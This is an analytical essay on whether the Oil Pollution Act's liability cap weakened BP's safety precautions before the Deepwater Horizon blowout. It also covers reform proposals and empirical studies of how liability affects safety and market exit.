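Soon after the blowout, BP promised to pay for the cleanup and all "legitimate claims." Under pressure from the Obama administration, it also set up a $20 billion compensation fund. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Obama, reported in January 2011 that the fund's claims office had paid more than $2.4 billion to over 164,000 claimants by December 11, 2010. That was already 32 times the cap, not counting claims by governments.

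BP was slower to give up the cap in court. Hals reports in *BP Tells Court It Waives $75 Million Limit on Oil Spill Liability* that BP's lawyers would not commit to a waiver at a hearing on Friday, October 15, 2010, and that the company called the cap "not relevant." BP filed a formal waiver the following Monday. In it, the company denied gross negligence, reserved the right to seek money from the other companies, and urged Transocean, Anadarko and MOEX to waive the cap too.

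In September 2014, Judge Carl Barbier found that BP's gross negligence and willful misconduct had caused the spill. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. The finding would have removed the cap even if BP had never waived it.

In 2015, BP agreed to pay $20.8 billion to settle with the federal government and the five Gulf states, including $5.5 billion in civil penalties under the Clean Water Act and $8.1 billion for natural resources. Natural resource damages fall under the cap. If the cap had applied, BP would have owed less than 1% of the $8.1 billion for all damages combined. BP's estimate of the spill's total cost rose from $41 billion in early 2011 to about $65 billion, including the cleanup and penalties, by 2018.

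In May 2010, Transocean asked a federal court to limit its liability to about $27 million under a much older cap, the shipowners' limitation law of 1851. That law generally limits an owner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus its earnings from the voyage, and the ship in this case was a drilling rig that had sunk. Courts have held that the 1851 law does not limit claims under the Oil Pollution Act, so the petition would mainly have limited other claims, such as those for injury and death.

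Barbier refused Transocean the limit in 2014 under the law's "privity or knowledge" test. By then the company had agreed to pay $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties, more than 50 times the limit it had proposed.

### Jones's argument

The fullest case that the cap contributed to the disaster comes from Jones (2010), in *Drill Baby . . . Spill Baby*. Jones, a lawyer for an association of clean water agencies, wrote it while BP was still paying early claims. His argument has four premises:

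1. The Act told BP that a spill would cost it the cleanup plus a trivial sum. By Jones's figures, $75 million was about 0.03% of BP's 2009 revenue.
2. BP's managers were intelligent people who weighed risks against rewards, so they must have taken the cap into account.
3. BP made a series of choices before the blowout that saved time or money at the expense of safety.
4. BP would probably not have made those choices without confidence that the cap would protect it.

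Jones supports the second premise with statements from two economists. Michael Greenstone told the New York Times that a company with a cap can mostly ignore damage beyond the cleanup, and so drills even where a spill would be horrific, such as close to shore. Craig Thomas, an economist at the bank PNC, told Jones that the cap had proved an illusion, encouraging BP to take the risk without protecting the company from the cost. For the third premise, Jones cites a congressional investigation whose leaders said that BP had repeatedly increased the risk of a blowout to save time or money.

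The economists explain how a cap could have this effect, and BP's record makes the third premise easy to believe. But when Jones calls it "inconceivable" that the cap played no part, he is making a judgment about how companies make decisions. He offers no document or witness showing that anyone at BP relied on the cap.

He also concedes that BP's managers may never have imagined such a large leak. This weakens his argument, because a cap affects a company's decisions only if the company thinks damages might exceed it. A $75 million cap would not influence a manager who thinks the worst spill would do $50 million of damage.

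BP knew that very large spills were possible. In its response plan for the Gulf, it claimed it could handle a blowout of 250,000 barrels a day, more than four times the highest rate reported at Macondo. But BP repeatedly described such a spill as unlikely and said it would do little environmental damage because the well was 48 miles from shore. If BP's managers believed this, they were underestimating the harm itself, regardless of who would have to pay for it.

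### Did BP expect the cap to hold?

BP had good reason to doubt that the cap would apply after a major blowout, since investigators would look for any breach of a safety rule that could lift it. Griggs concludes that, on the facts of the case, BP's liability was not capped. He cites the uncapped removal costs, the possibility of state claims, and press reports and testimony about regulatory violations.

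Griggs, however, was writing after the blowout, with evidence that BP did not have when it planned the well. BP's waiver also came after the blowout, so it is weak evidence of what BP had expected earlier. By October 2010, BP would have faced an angry government and a lawsuit it might well have lost if it had fought for the cap. It may have waived the cap because it had never counted on it, or because the cap was no longer worth defending once the facts came out.

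This difference affects how much the cap could have weakened precaution. Suppose a blowout would cost an oil company $20 billion in cleanup, penalties and its own losses, and do another $20 billion of damage to other people. In the earlier model of a hypothetical plant, the yearly chance of an accident is inversely proportional to what the firm expects to lose if one happens. If the company is certain the cap will hold, it expects to lose about $20 billion instead of $40 billion, and the chance of a blowout doubles. If it thinks the cap has only a one-in-four chance of holding, it expects to lose $35 billion, and the chance of a blowout rises by only about a seventh.

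A breakable cap also gives a company an extra reason to follow safety rules, which the example leaves out. How strong that reason is depends on the rules, and the rules for deepwater wells were weak. For instance, the National Commission found that no regulation required the negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure in a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The Deepwater Horizon crew's misreading of that test was a major cause of the blowout.

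Thomas's idea of an illusory cap describes the worst possible result, in which BP took less care because it believed the cap would limit its liability, and the cap then failed to do so. This would explain both the shortcuts and the $65 billion bill. It would also mean that BP's lawyers and managers misread a short list of exceptions in the statute, which is possible but needs evidence.

### Could BP have paid for the whole loss?

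BP could afford to pay damages above the cap, so the cap could have weakened its incentive to take precautions. Jones puts BP's net assets at more than $136 billion at the end of 2009. BP later paid tens of billions of dollars in costs without going bankrupt, which is better evidence of its ability to pay.

BP's wealth both supports and weakens Jones's argument. Because BP could pay, a cap that held would have saved it billions of dollars, whereas a small company might have spent everything it had on the cleanup and gained nothing from a limit on damages. But BP's wealth also gave it a great deal to lose even under the cap. It would still have owed removal costs and penalties, and its shareholders would still have lost the well and much of the company's reputation.

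A careful company facing losses of that size would have waited for a few more pieces of equipment. BP did not wait, which suggests that something besides the cap was wrong. The National Commission calls it a "culture of complacency." Deepwater wells were very profitable, no crisis had occurred for years, and both the companies and the government had come to feel safe.

### The decisions on the rig

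By April 20, the crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well until BP could return to produce oil. This meant sealing the bottom with cement, testing the seal, and replacing the heavy drilling mud, which held back the oil, with much lighter seawater. The cement failed, the crew misread the test, and oil and gas rose toward the rig for some time before anyone reacted.

The National Commission lists nine decisions that increased the risk, and finds that each had a less risky alternative. Seven saved time, and the effect of the other two on time was unclear. Centralizers keep the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it, and BP's engineers did not wait for more of the kind they preferred. The cement job went ahead before anyone had confirmed that Halliburton's cement mixture was stable. BP also skipped a test that would have evaluated the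 cement once it was in place.

This supports Jones's third premise, that the companies' choices saved time but reduced safety, but not the fourth. The commission says it cannot tell whether anyone at BP or the other companies consciously chose a riskier option because it was cheaper. It found no sign that the people responsible had formally compared the risks of the alternatives. An engineer who never estimates the chance of a blowout cannot calculate the expected liability, whether the company would owe $75 million or $20 billion.

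The plan for leaving the well shows how informally BP's team worked. On April 12, the team planned to set a cement plug less than 1,000 feet below the sea floor. Two days later, an engineer proposed setting it in mud before the crew pumped in the seawater. By April 20, the plan was to remove 3,300 feet of mud from below the sea floor before setting the plug in seawater. For part of this procedure, the cement at the bottom of the well would be the only physical barrier between the oil and the rig. None of these changes seems to have gone through a formal review. Federal rules normally required the plug to be within 1,000 feet of the sea floor, but the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, approved the exception.

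Some of the failures did not save anyone money. On December 23, 2009, gas entered one of Transocean's rigs in the North Sea while its crew was pumping seawater into a well that had passed the same kind of test. The crew closed the well in time, but the incident led to 11 days of extra work and cost Transocean more than £5 million. The company prepared a presentation warning that tested barriers can fail, and later sent an advisory to some of its North Sea rigs. By Transocean's own account, neither reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon. Sending them to that crew would have cost almost nothing, so it is hard to see how a cap on damages could explain the failure.

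The commission concludes that the root causes were management and communication failures at the companies, together with weak regulation. It does not mention the cap in its account of those causes.

### Preparing for a spill

The cap could still have affected safety even if no engineer thought about it. Engineers who choose a cement test rely on the staff, training and procedures that their company paid for years earlier. If executives and investors expect a disaster to cost the company less, they have less reason to pay for a review of every late change, better alarms, or equipment that can close a well a mile underwater. The engineers would then take risks because of the cap without knowing it.

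In its recommendations, the National Commission argues that a cap far below the possible damage distorts companies' choices about precautions. It says the cap and the small amounts of insurance or other funds the law required gave oil companies little reason to improve safety. It also reports that spending on safety, containment and spill response had not kept up with the industry's rapid move into deep water. Cleanup crews in 2010 still relied on floating barriers, chemical dispersants and skimmers, as they had after the Exxon Valdez spill 21 years earlier.

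The industry's response plans were especially poor. According to Griggs, the major companies' Gulf plans reused text written for the Arctic and listed walruses among the animals at risk. BP's plan named contractors and listed equipment such as skimmers, but did not explain how the company would use it in a deepwater blowout. The plan left out the remotely operated underwater vehicles that BP eventually needed to cap the well, which took 86 days. Other companies were no better prepared, so BP's recklessness alone cannot explain the poor planning.

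Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's model would predict this pattern, since a cap mainly discourages measures that limit the damage. But the oil law, unlike their model, leaves removal costs uncapped. A device that closes a well in 5 days instead of 86 would save its owner enormous cleanup costs even with damages capped. The cap should therefore mainly discourage measures that protect other people without reducing the cleanup, such as drilling farther from a fishing ground.

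Explanations other than the cap fit the poor response plans at least as well. The law already required each company to prepare for its worst possible spill, but the Minerals Management Service approved plans that did not do so. With or without a cap, a company also gains less from developing containment equipment if its rivals can borrow the design after an accident. And if executives thought a blowout was almost impossible, even unlimited liability would have added little to their expected costs.

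### What evidence would show an effect

The most direct evidence would be the companies' internal records. These would show that the cap affected precaution if a company rejected a safety device in a budget proposal because damages could not exceed $75 million, or treated $75 million as the most it could owe when deciding on insurance or assessing risk. If the records showed that the companies expected to owe more than the cap after a major spill, Jones's argument would fail for them.

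Researchers could also compare companies. If the cap reduced precaution, it should have done so mostly at rich companies, which had the most to lose without it, and very little at companies that the cleanup alone would bankrupt. But rich companies also drill in deeper water, which is more dangerous for other reasons. *Deepwater Drilling*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that the yearly probability of an incident such as a fire, injury or spill rises from roughly 10% in 500 feet of water to roughly 70% in 5,000 feet. The increase holds after accounting for production, equipment complexity and the company in charge. Researchers who ignored depth could easily blame the cap for accidents that deep water caused.

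Another test is which precautions companies took. If the cap mattered, they should have spent less on measures that protect fisheries and beaches than on measures that save the rig or reduce the cleanup. As Greenstone suggests, they should also have been more willing to drill near valuable coastline than similar companies in countries without a cap. But it would be hard to find wells similar enough for a fair comparison.

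Comparing safety in the Gulf before and after 2010 doesn't settle whether the cap contributed to the disaster. Boesch (2013), a member of the National Commission, told Congress in June of that year that the Interior Department had adopted many of the commission's safety recommendations but that lawmakers had not yet dealt with the liability limits. Any improvement in those three years could therefore have come from stricter regulation or fear of another disaster. It could also have come from oil companies expecting greater liability even though the cap hadn't changed, because they had just watched BP pay far more than $75 million and had reason to expect that the cap would not protect them either.

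### Other limits on civil liability

The cap was only one reason a company might not pay for all the harm it does. The legal scholar Ronen Perry considers this broader problem in *The Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and the Limits of Civil Liability* (2011). Some of the other limits on liability are in the Oil Pollution Act itself and would remain if Congress abolished the cap.

The Act covers only the kinds of loss it lists. Only governments and Indian tribes can claim for harm to natural resources, so someone who valued an unspoiled marsh but earned nothing from it has no claim. A fishing guide can claim lost profits. But according to the Congressional Research Service, if BP rejects the claim and the guide turns to the federal spill fund, the guide must prove that the oil harmed property or natural resources, that this reduced the guide's income, and by how much compared with a normal season.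 The company doesn't pay for harm that nobody can prove, so that harm gives it no reason to take care.

Even valid claims can take a long time to pay. BP's claims office said that large numbers of fraudulent and undocumented claims had slowed its work, and the Justice Department urged it to move faster. A business that closes while waiting for payment may lose more than the payment covers.

A polluter's wealth also limits how much it can pay for a spill. The National Commission observes that a company with less money than BP would probably not have provided a multibillion-dollar fund, and might have gone bankrupt long before paying for the damage.

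## Would ending the oil spill cap have driven smaller companies out?

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, Congress considered raising or abolishing the $75 million cap on an offshore operator's liability for damages. Ending the cap would probably not have driven smaller companies out by itself, though opponents warned that only the largest oil companies could keep drilling. A company that already can't pay for a disaster loses nothing more when the law makes it owe more. A rule that companies must prove they can pay was a much greater threat to smaller ones.

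### The debate in Congress

Ramseur counted more than 150 congressional proposals related to the spill and at least 63 hearings by House and Senate committees. One House bill, the Big Oil Bailout Prevention Act, would have raised the cap to $10 billion. In July 2010 the House passed a broader bill that would have removed the cap, but the Senate never passed it.

The existing limits were hard to defend. A briefing from the time, *Background on Oil Spills and Liability Limits*, lists a cap of $350 million for onshore facilities and deepwater ports, more than four times the cap for offshore wells. Offshore operators usually had to show that they could pay only $35 million, or $150 million for a facility that could spill more than 105,000 barrels, and one proof covered all of a company's wells. A company with $50 million could therefore drill legally without being able to pay damages up to the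 cap.

Holland & Knight's *Partner Vincent Foley Provides Congressional Testimony on Oil Pollution Liability* reports the warning about smaller companies. Foley, a maritime lawyer who mainly represented shipowners, oil companies and insurers, told a Senate committee on June 9, 2010, that much higher limits could leave "only major players" in business. But he was describing tankers, whose small and mid-sized owners carried most of the oil that the United States imported. These owners could afford to prove their ability to pay only because shipowners' mutual insurance clubs offered up to $1 billion of pollution cover per incident. If Congress required more than the clubs would insure, they might find no cover.

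Drilling companies faced a similar problem. On the same day, Robert Hartwig of the Insurance Information Institute told a House committee that insurers could not possibly raise $10 billion of cover for offshore energy, because rare, extreme and unpredictable losses were too difficult to insure. Three months later, the reinsurer Munich Re announced a plan that might provide $10 billion to $20 billion of cover for each rig. This was only a plan, not a policy that drillers could buy, but it suggests that Hartwig had underestimated what insurers might offer once a law created demand. Insurers had given similar warnings during earlier debates over pollution laws, and these had proved unfounded, according to Resources for the Future.

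One reply to the warning is that a company that can't pay for a blowout shouldn't be drilling. Mark Cohen and three colleagues made a version of this argument in a study for Resources for the Future. Of the 32 companies drilling in deep water in the Gulf in 2009, 16 had a market value below $30 billion, which Cohen and his colleagues took as the low end of the harm that the Deepwater Horizon spill did to others. If some of these smaller companies left, oil prices might rise slightly and the government might earn less from leases. They thought this cost was probably smaller than the risk of a spill that a small company couldn't pay for, but acknowledged that only an empirical study could settle the question.

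### Why the cap mattered most to large companies

The study's main finding about company size is that raising the cap does not make a company more careful if its assets are already below the cap. Suppose a blowout costs $10 billion to clean up and does another $20 billion of damage. The table shows what three uninsured companies would pay, including cleanup costs, which are not capped, but excluding penalties.

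| Company's assets | Payment with the $75 million cap | Payment without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $15 billion | $10.1 billion | $15 billion |
| $100 billion | $10.1 billion | $30 billion |

Ending the cap would give the largest company a much stronger reason to prevent the blowout and would change nothing for the smallest. It could even give small companies an advantage over large ones, since they could ignore the extra liability when deciding how much to spend on safety. Cohen and colleagues point out that liability gives companies a reason to stay small.

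The cap can still help a small company after a smaller spill. If the cleanup cost $20 million and the damage came to $500 million, the company with $2 billion would pay $95 million under the cap and $520 million without it. Its lenders and partners might consider the larger liability before financing a well. But the company would probably survive the spill, so removing the cap would give it a reason to take more care without necessarily forcing it out.

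Requiring proof of funds has a different effect. If Congress required every operator to prove it could pay $30 billion, a company with $2 billion would need $28 billion from insurers or partners. With a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a blowout, a fair premium for that cover would be $28 million a year, and a productive well might earn enough to pay it. The company might still have to stop drilling if no insurer were willing to promise $28 billion.

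Requiring proof of funds without raising the cap would also not make companies more careful, because they would have to hold more money but would owe no more after a spill. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend raising the cap and the proof-of-funds requirement together.

### Sharing a well with a larger company

A smaller company can also stay in deepwater drilling by owning part of a well, as Anadarko and MOEX did at Macondo. Under the Oil Pollution Act, each leaseholder is liable for the full damages, so victims can collect from whichever one has money. A wealthy partner therefore has reason to check how a less wealthy one operates, because it may have to pay the other's share.

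Ending the cap would strengthen that reason. The wealthy partner might respond by requiring the smaller company to carry insurance, charging it more for its share, or refusing to work with it. The smaller company could then lose access to deepwater wells even if no law excluded it. Joint ownership would probably keep some smaller companies in deepwater drilling, but mostly as minority investors in wells that a large company ran.

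Driving smaller companies out would make drilling safer only if large companies were more careful than small ones. Cohen and colleagues do not measure this, since their analysis is qualitative. They cite research finding that financially weak companies were more likely to commit environmental crimes, but a company's size does not determine its financial condition.

BP's record shows that large companies are not always careful. At its Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, cost-cutting determined half of each employee's bonus and safety only a tenth. The safety measure counted injuries to workers, which are a poor indicator of the risk of an explosion. A large company has more to lose in a disaster, but its managers may not act on that if the company pays them mainly to cut costs.

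### A separate cap for each well

Cohen and colleagues proposed increasing liability by giving each well its own cap, equal to the harm its worst possible spill could do, and requiring the operator to buy insurance up to that amount. A low-pressure well in shallow water would need much less cover than a high-pressure well in deep water. Smaller companies could therefore keep drilling the less dangerous wells, even if they couldn't insure the others.

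In principle, this kind of cap doesn't reduce precaution, because it is at least as high as the harm any spill could cause. Insurers' inspections could also add to the government's. In 2009 the government had 55 inspectors flying to offshore facilities in the Gulf, enough to visit each production facility about once a year.

The proposal requires insurers to cover very large losses, and its designers expected companies to need even more cover than Munich Re's $10 billion to $20 billion. If no insurer would sell enough, companies could instead prove that they had the money themselves. This requirement would exclude smaller companies from the most dangerous wells.

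An industry pool like the one reactor owners have could keep more of the smaller companies in business. To stop careless companies from passing their risk to the others, Cohen and colleagues would vary the fee with the danger of the well and the company's safety practices.

### Liability plus a yearly tax

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, observed that no company can pay for the very worst spill and proposed a two-tier system. In the first tier, the company that drills the well is strictly liable up to the amount it has proved it can pay, which they suggested setting at about $20 billion for deepwater wells in the Gulf. In the second, the company pays a yearly tax equal to the expected harm above that amount, whether or not a spill happens.

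In their example, a well has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a spill that does more than $20 billion of harm, and such a spill does $50 billion of harm on average. The expected excess loss sets the tax:

1/1,000 × ($50 billion − $20 billion) = $30 million a year

The company can also expect to pay $20 million a year in damages for such spills, so its total expected cost is $50 million, the same as the expected harm. It will therefore drill only if the well is worth its full risk. Under an ordinary cap of $20 billion, the company would not have to pay the other $30 million.

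The tax corrects the amount of drilling more reliably than it corrects precaution. If the government lowers the tax when a company makes its well safer, the company gains the full benefit of each improvement. If companies pay $30 million for every deepwater well, however safe it is, safety spending reduces only a company's expected liability for the first $20 billion of damages. In the earlier model of a hypothetical plant, a company with $20 billion at stake would leave the chance of an accident 2.5 times as high as a company with $50 billion at stake would.

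Smaller companies would have to reach the $20 billion threshold, but they would not need enough money for the worst imaginable spill. They could count insurance and expected payments from their partners toward the threshold. Viscusi and Zeckhauser accepted that a high threshold would reduce competition by limiting the number of companies that could drill. They wanted regulators to study the likely losses before choosing one.

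A lower threshold with a higher tax would admit more companies. In the same example, a $5 billion threshold would raise the tax to $45 million and reduce the expected damages to $5 million. The total would stay at $50 million, but much more of the company's incentive to take care would depend on how accurately the government set the tax.

The main difficulty with both this tax and separate caps for each well is estimating the risk. Before the blowout, the industry and the government used a model that put the most likely size of a large spill at Macondo at 4,600 barrels. It predicted no more than 26,000 barrels over 40 years of production on six leases. The blowout released more than 150 times that amount, so a tax or cap based on the model would have been far too low.

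The money would also take time to build up. Fifty wells paying $30 million each would bring in $1.5 billion a year, so it would take 20 years to collect the $30 billion that one such spill would cost the fund. If the spill came before then, taxpayers would have to advance the money or victims would have to wait.

### What Congress left in place

Congress never abolished the cap, but regulators have adjusted it for inflation, most recently to $167.8 million. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can now spend at most $1.5 billion on one incident, up from $1 billion in 2010.

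If another spill like Deepwater Horizon did $20 billion of damage, a company still protected by the cap would owe $167.8 million in damages. Even if the fund spent the full $1.5 billion it can spend on one incident on damages and nothing on cleanup, about $18.3 billion would remain unpaid. Ramseur warned in 2011 that raising that limit might not be enough, because the fund might not hold enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

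The per-barrel oil tax that finances the fund, which was eight cents in 2010, resembles the second tier of Viscusi and Zeckhauser's proposal because oil companies pay it before a spill happens. But the tax per barrel is the same for dangerous and safe wells, so it gives companies no reason to take more care.

### What the Coast Guard's figures can show

A May 2026 Coast Guard report counts 63 costly offshore incidents since 1990, excluding Deepwater Horizon and the Taylor Energy leak. The Taylor leak began in 2004, when a hurricane brought down the company's platform off Louisiana, and lasted more than a decade. The report records only one offshore spill above the cap.

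This record suggests that the cap rarely matters in ordinary offshore spills, so a higher cap would have added little to what smaller companies paid for most accidents, unless they also had to prove that they had more money. It also gives some support to people who wanted to keep the existing system because catastrophic spills are rare.

We can learn very little about how rare such cases are from one in about 65. By the usual statistical standard, that count is consistent with a true share between 0.04% and 8%, and even that range assumes that the risk stayed the same as the industry moved into deeper water. In his 2010 testimony, Foley cited an earlier Coast Guard report that found 17 spills above their limits between 1993 and 2004, all from vessels. Anyone who used that record to judge offshore drilling would have had no warning of the Macondo spill.

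An average is also a poor guide when one disaster can outweigh all the others. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that the largest loss of a given type may be three or even ten times the second largest. A California well released nine million barrels in 1910, nearly twice their figure for Deepwater Horizon. Another ten years without a large spill would do little to rule out a future spill that costs far more than BP paid.

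The Coast Guard has more evidence about ships. For 97 vessel spills that exceeded their liability limits, the fund bears about 68% of the cost. A vessel's limit applies to cleanup costs as well as damages, so cleanup costs alone can exceed it, whereas an offshore well's cap applies only to damages. The 68% figure shows how much of the cost a cap can shift from shipowners to everyone who pays the oil tax. It doesn't show whether shipowners took less care as a result, or what share of the next large offshore spill's cost the fund would bear.

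These figures also cannot show how many drilling companies would have left the Gulf, because Congress neither removed the cap nor required companies to prove that they had $20 billion. Bond requirements for onshore wells, which make drillers set money aside in advance, are a better test of how smaller companies respond.

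## What happened to safety where liability was raised or lowered?

The best evidence on how liability affects safety comes from natural experiments, in which a new law or court ruling changes liability for some firms but not for similar ones, so researchers can compare the two groups. The experiments covered here involve abandoned oil wells, factory pollution and hospital injuries, which are all common enough for researchers to count.

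The studies examine different legal changes. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examined a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to carry insurance for environmental damage. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) looked at pollution after a Supreme Court ruling shielded some parent companies' assets from liability. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) measured patient safety after states capped malpractice damages. *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (National Research Council, 1998) analyzed oil spills after a 1990 law that raised shipowners' liability and imposed new safety rules at the same time.

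| Study | What changed | Comparison | Care or firms leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boomhower | Compulsory cover, extended to all producers | Firms due to comply just after the rule began and firms renewing just before; Texas and Louisiana | Both |
| Akey and Appel | Assets within a court's reach, reduced | Regions where the ruling changed the law and regions where it did not | Care |
| Zabinski and Black | Cap on damages, introduced | Five states with new caps and states without them | Care |
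| National Research Council | Cap raised, along with many safety rules | Spills before and after 1990 | Cannot separate them |

### Compulsory cover for Texas oil producers

When a Texas oil well stops producing, its operator has to plug it with cement to keep oil and salt water out of the groundwater. Some operators closed their companies instead and left the state with an "orphan well". Fines did little to stop them. In 2001 and 2002 the state collected only about a third of the $5.2 million in penalties it had imposed on producers, mostly because those that didn't pay had gone out of business, according to *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015), a dissertation that includes an earlier version of the study.

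Texas had required some producers to carry bonds since 1991, but firms with good records could pay $100 a year instead. In June 2001 the legislature ended that exemption. Nearly all producers complied by buying a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay the state if the producer leaves damage behind. A firm with up to ten wells could cover them with a $25,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of that amount a year ($250 to $625), but could charge 15% ($3,750) or more if a firm was short of money or had a poor safety record.

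The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual license. The state assigned the renewal months, so firms could not delay compliance by choosing a later one. Boomhower compared firms due to renew shortly before March 2002 with firms due shortly after.

The rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry by 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points, from about 10%, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. That is roughly 300 extra departures among the state's approximately 5,300 producers, far fewer than the thousands warned of in one newspaper column. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28.3% left in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at about 7%. Louisiana had no similar jump, so a national shock to the oil industry is an unlikely explanation.

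Boomhower found that the departing firms had broken environmental rules 42% more often per well than the firms that stayed, and were more than twice as likely to face plugging costs of over two years' revenue. Other operators took over about 88% of the departing firms' leases, so most of the drilling sites stayed in use. Small firms that remained in business cut their output by about 5%.

Boomhower also found large environmental improvements. The number of wells orphaned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to 3. Relative to the number of leases those firms had operated, it fell by 65%. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25% overall and by 33% among the smallest 80% of firms. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out that violations by large drillers did not change noticeably. This supports the judgment-proof explanation, since large drillers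 could already pay for their damage and the rule gave them little new reason to take care.

Firms that stayed also became more careful. According to the dissertation, violations per well fell by 19% across all firms and by 16% among those that stayed, so the departure of bad operators explains only a small part of the drop. Both figures are imprecise.

The study's main weakness is that its environmental results rely largely on comparing the years before and after the rule. Boomhower found no other change in Texas regulations likely to explain them, but the bonds can't easily explain the whole drop in blowouts, the accidents closest to a disaster. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%. Before the rule, the smaller firms that together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas accounted for only 40% of blowouts, so even if they had stopped having blowouts altogether, the total would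 have fallen by only 40%. Either large producers also became safer, though it isn't clear why the bonds would have made them so, or something besides the bonds helped reduce blowouts.

Comparing Texas with Louisiana reduces the estimate to 51%, but by the usual statistical standard the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 97%. The bonds may therefore have prevented many blowouts or very few.

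Part of the fall in orphan wells may also have come from firms transferring wells to other firms rather than plugging them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman later found, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, that low-revenue American oil and gas wells were especially likely to pass to lower-revenue firms, and that owners were less likely to plug wells that had changed hands. The Texas rule did not fully prevent such transfers, because a firm with five wells could buy five more without needing a larger bond.

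Compulsory insurance also seems to have worked for underground chemical tanks. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), whom Boomhower cites, found fewer leaks in seven states after tank owners were required to buy private insurance. They had only state-level data, so they could say little about which owners became more careful and which left the business.

### Parent companies and their subsidiaries' pollution

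The federal Superfund law makes companies pay to clean up land they have contaminated with hazardous waste. If a subsidiary can't afford the cleanup, the government may try to collect from its parent company. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts made this easier than others did.

The Supreme Court settled the matter that year in *United States v. Bestfoods*. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* explains that a parent would have to pay only if it had itself managed the operations that caused the pollution, or if ordinary company law allowed a court to disregard the separation between the two companies. The ruling protected parents in regions where courts had been stricter and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries' pollution in the two sets of regions.

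Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parent companies gained protection from liability. These subsidiaries invested less in reducing pollution, and Akey and Appel found no sign that they had produced more. In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, the Oxford finance scholar Sussman (2019) puts the fall in production-related pollution control at 15% to 17%.

The ruling therefore seems to have reduced care without changing the activity level. According to Akey and Appel, the increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof model predicts. A subsidiary with enough money would pay for its own cleanup whether or not its parent was protected.

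Like other studies of this kind, this one assumes that pollution in the two sets of regions would have followed the same trend without the ruling. Regions differ in their industries and state regulations, and any other change that affected them differently after 1998 could distort the result. The study measures routine pollution, which a company can reduce predictably by spending more, so it doesn't show how much more likely a plant is to explode when its parent company is safe from lawsuits.

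Alberini and Austin (2002, cited in Boomhower's dissertation) similarly found fewer toxic accidents in states with strict liability than in states where victims had to prove negligence, except among the smallest firms. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of safety before and after a sudden change in the law, because states with strict liability may differ in other ways that affect safety.

### Caps on malpractice damages

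Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped non-economic damages in malpractice cases between 2003 and 2005. These damages compensate patients for losses such as pain and suffering rather than medical bills or lost wages. Zabinski and Black compared hospitals in the five states with hospitals in states that had not made the change. They measured safety with the Patient Safety Indicators, a federal health agency's standard measures of harm to hospital patients.

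Preventable injuries became more common after states introduced the caps, though Relias Media, a publisher for health care professionals, reports that deaths did not increase. This is the most direct test of a cap among the studies in the table, because the limit on damages changed without a package of new safety rules. The result supports the theory that a cap reduces precaution, at least where hospitals and doctors would otherwise have to pay more.

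A malpractice cap differs from a cap on catastrophic accidents, however, because it limits only one type of damages for each patient. A hospital still owes each patient's medical bills and lost wages, and its total liability rises with the number of injured patients, without a ceiling like the one for a reactor accident.

The malpractice study's main weakness is that only five states changed their laws, all within about two years. Anything else that made hospitals in those states less safe, or led their staff to report more injuries, could look like an effect of the caps. The study also measures care inside hospitals, so it does not show whether caps persuaded more doctors to stay in practice, a common argument for them.

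Researchers disagree about how strongly liability affects precaution, even for common accidents. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) used hospital and health surveys covering the late 1970s to 2008 and estimated that malpractice liability had at most a modest effect on the quality of care. Nearly a dozen studies of liability and driving have produced mixed results, according to Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship.

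### Tanker spills after the 1990 oil law

After the Oil Pollution Act substantially raised tanker owners' liability, spills became rarer and smaller. In an early account of its work, published by the National Academies, the committee behind the Council's report said all five data sources it was examining showed a decline over the previous five years. It added that nobody was likely to find the precise reasons.

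The law also required tankers in American waters to have double hulls, so that oil might not spill if a collision or grounding tore the outer hull. The deadlines for existing single-hull ships ranged from 1995 to 2015. Many of these ships were still sailing when spills began to decline, so double hulls probably explain little of the early decline.

The higher liability may not explain this, because other changes came at around the same time. The Coast Guard issued more than 30 sets of rules under the Act, including requirements for spill response plans. The National Research Council also lists safety measures by port authorities, stricter checks by the societies that certify ships, and better inspections by the companies that hire tankers.

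Higher liability may itself have caused some of the other changes in tanker safety. An oil company may inspect a tanker more carefully before hiring it because a spill could now lead to larger claims. Researchers will underestimate the effect of liability if they treat such inspections as a separate cause, and overestimate it if they credit liability with the whole decline in spills. Comparing American waters with the rest of the world would not solve the problem, because the same ships sail in both and other countries soon adopted similar standards.

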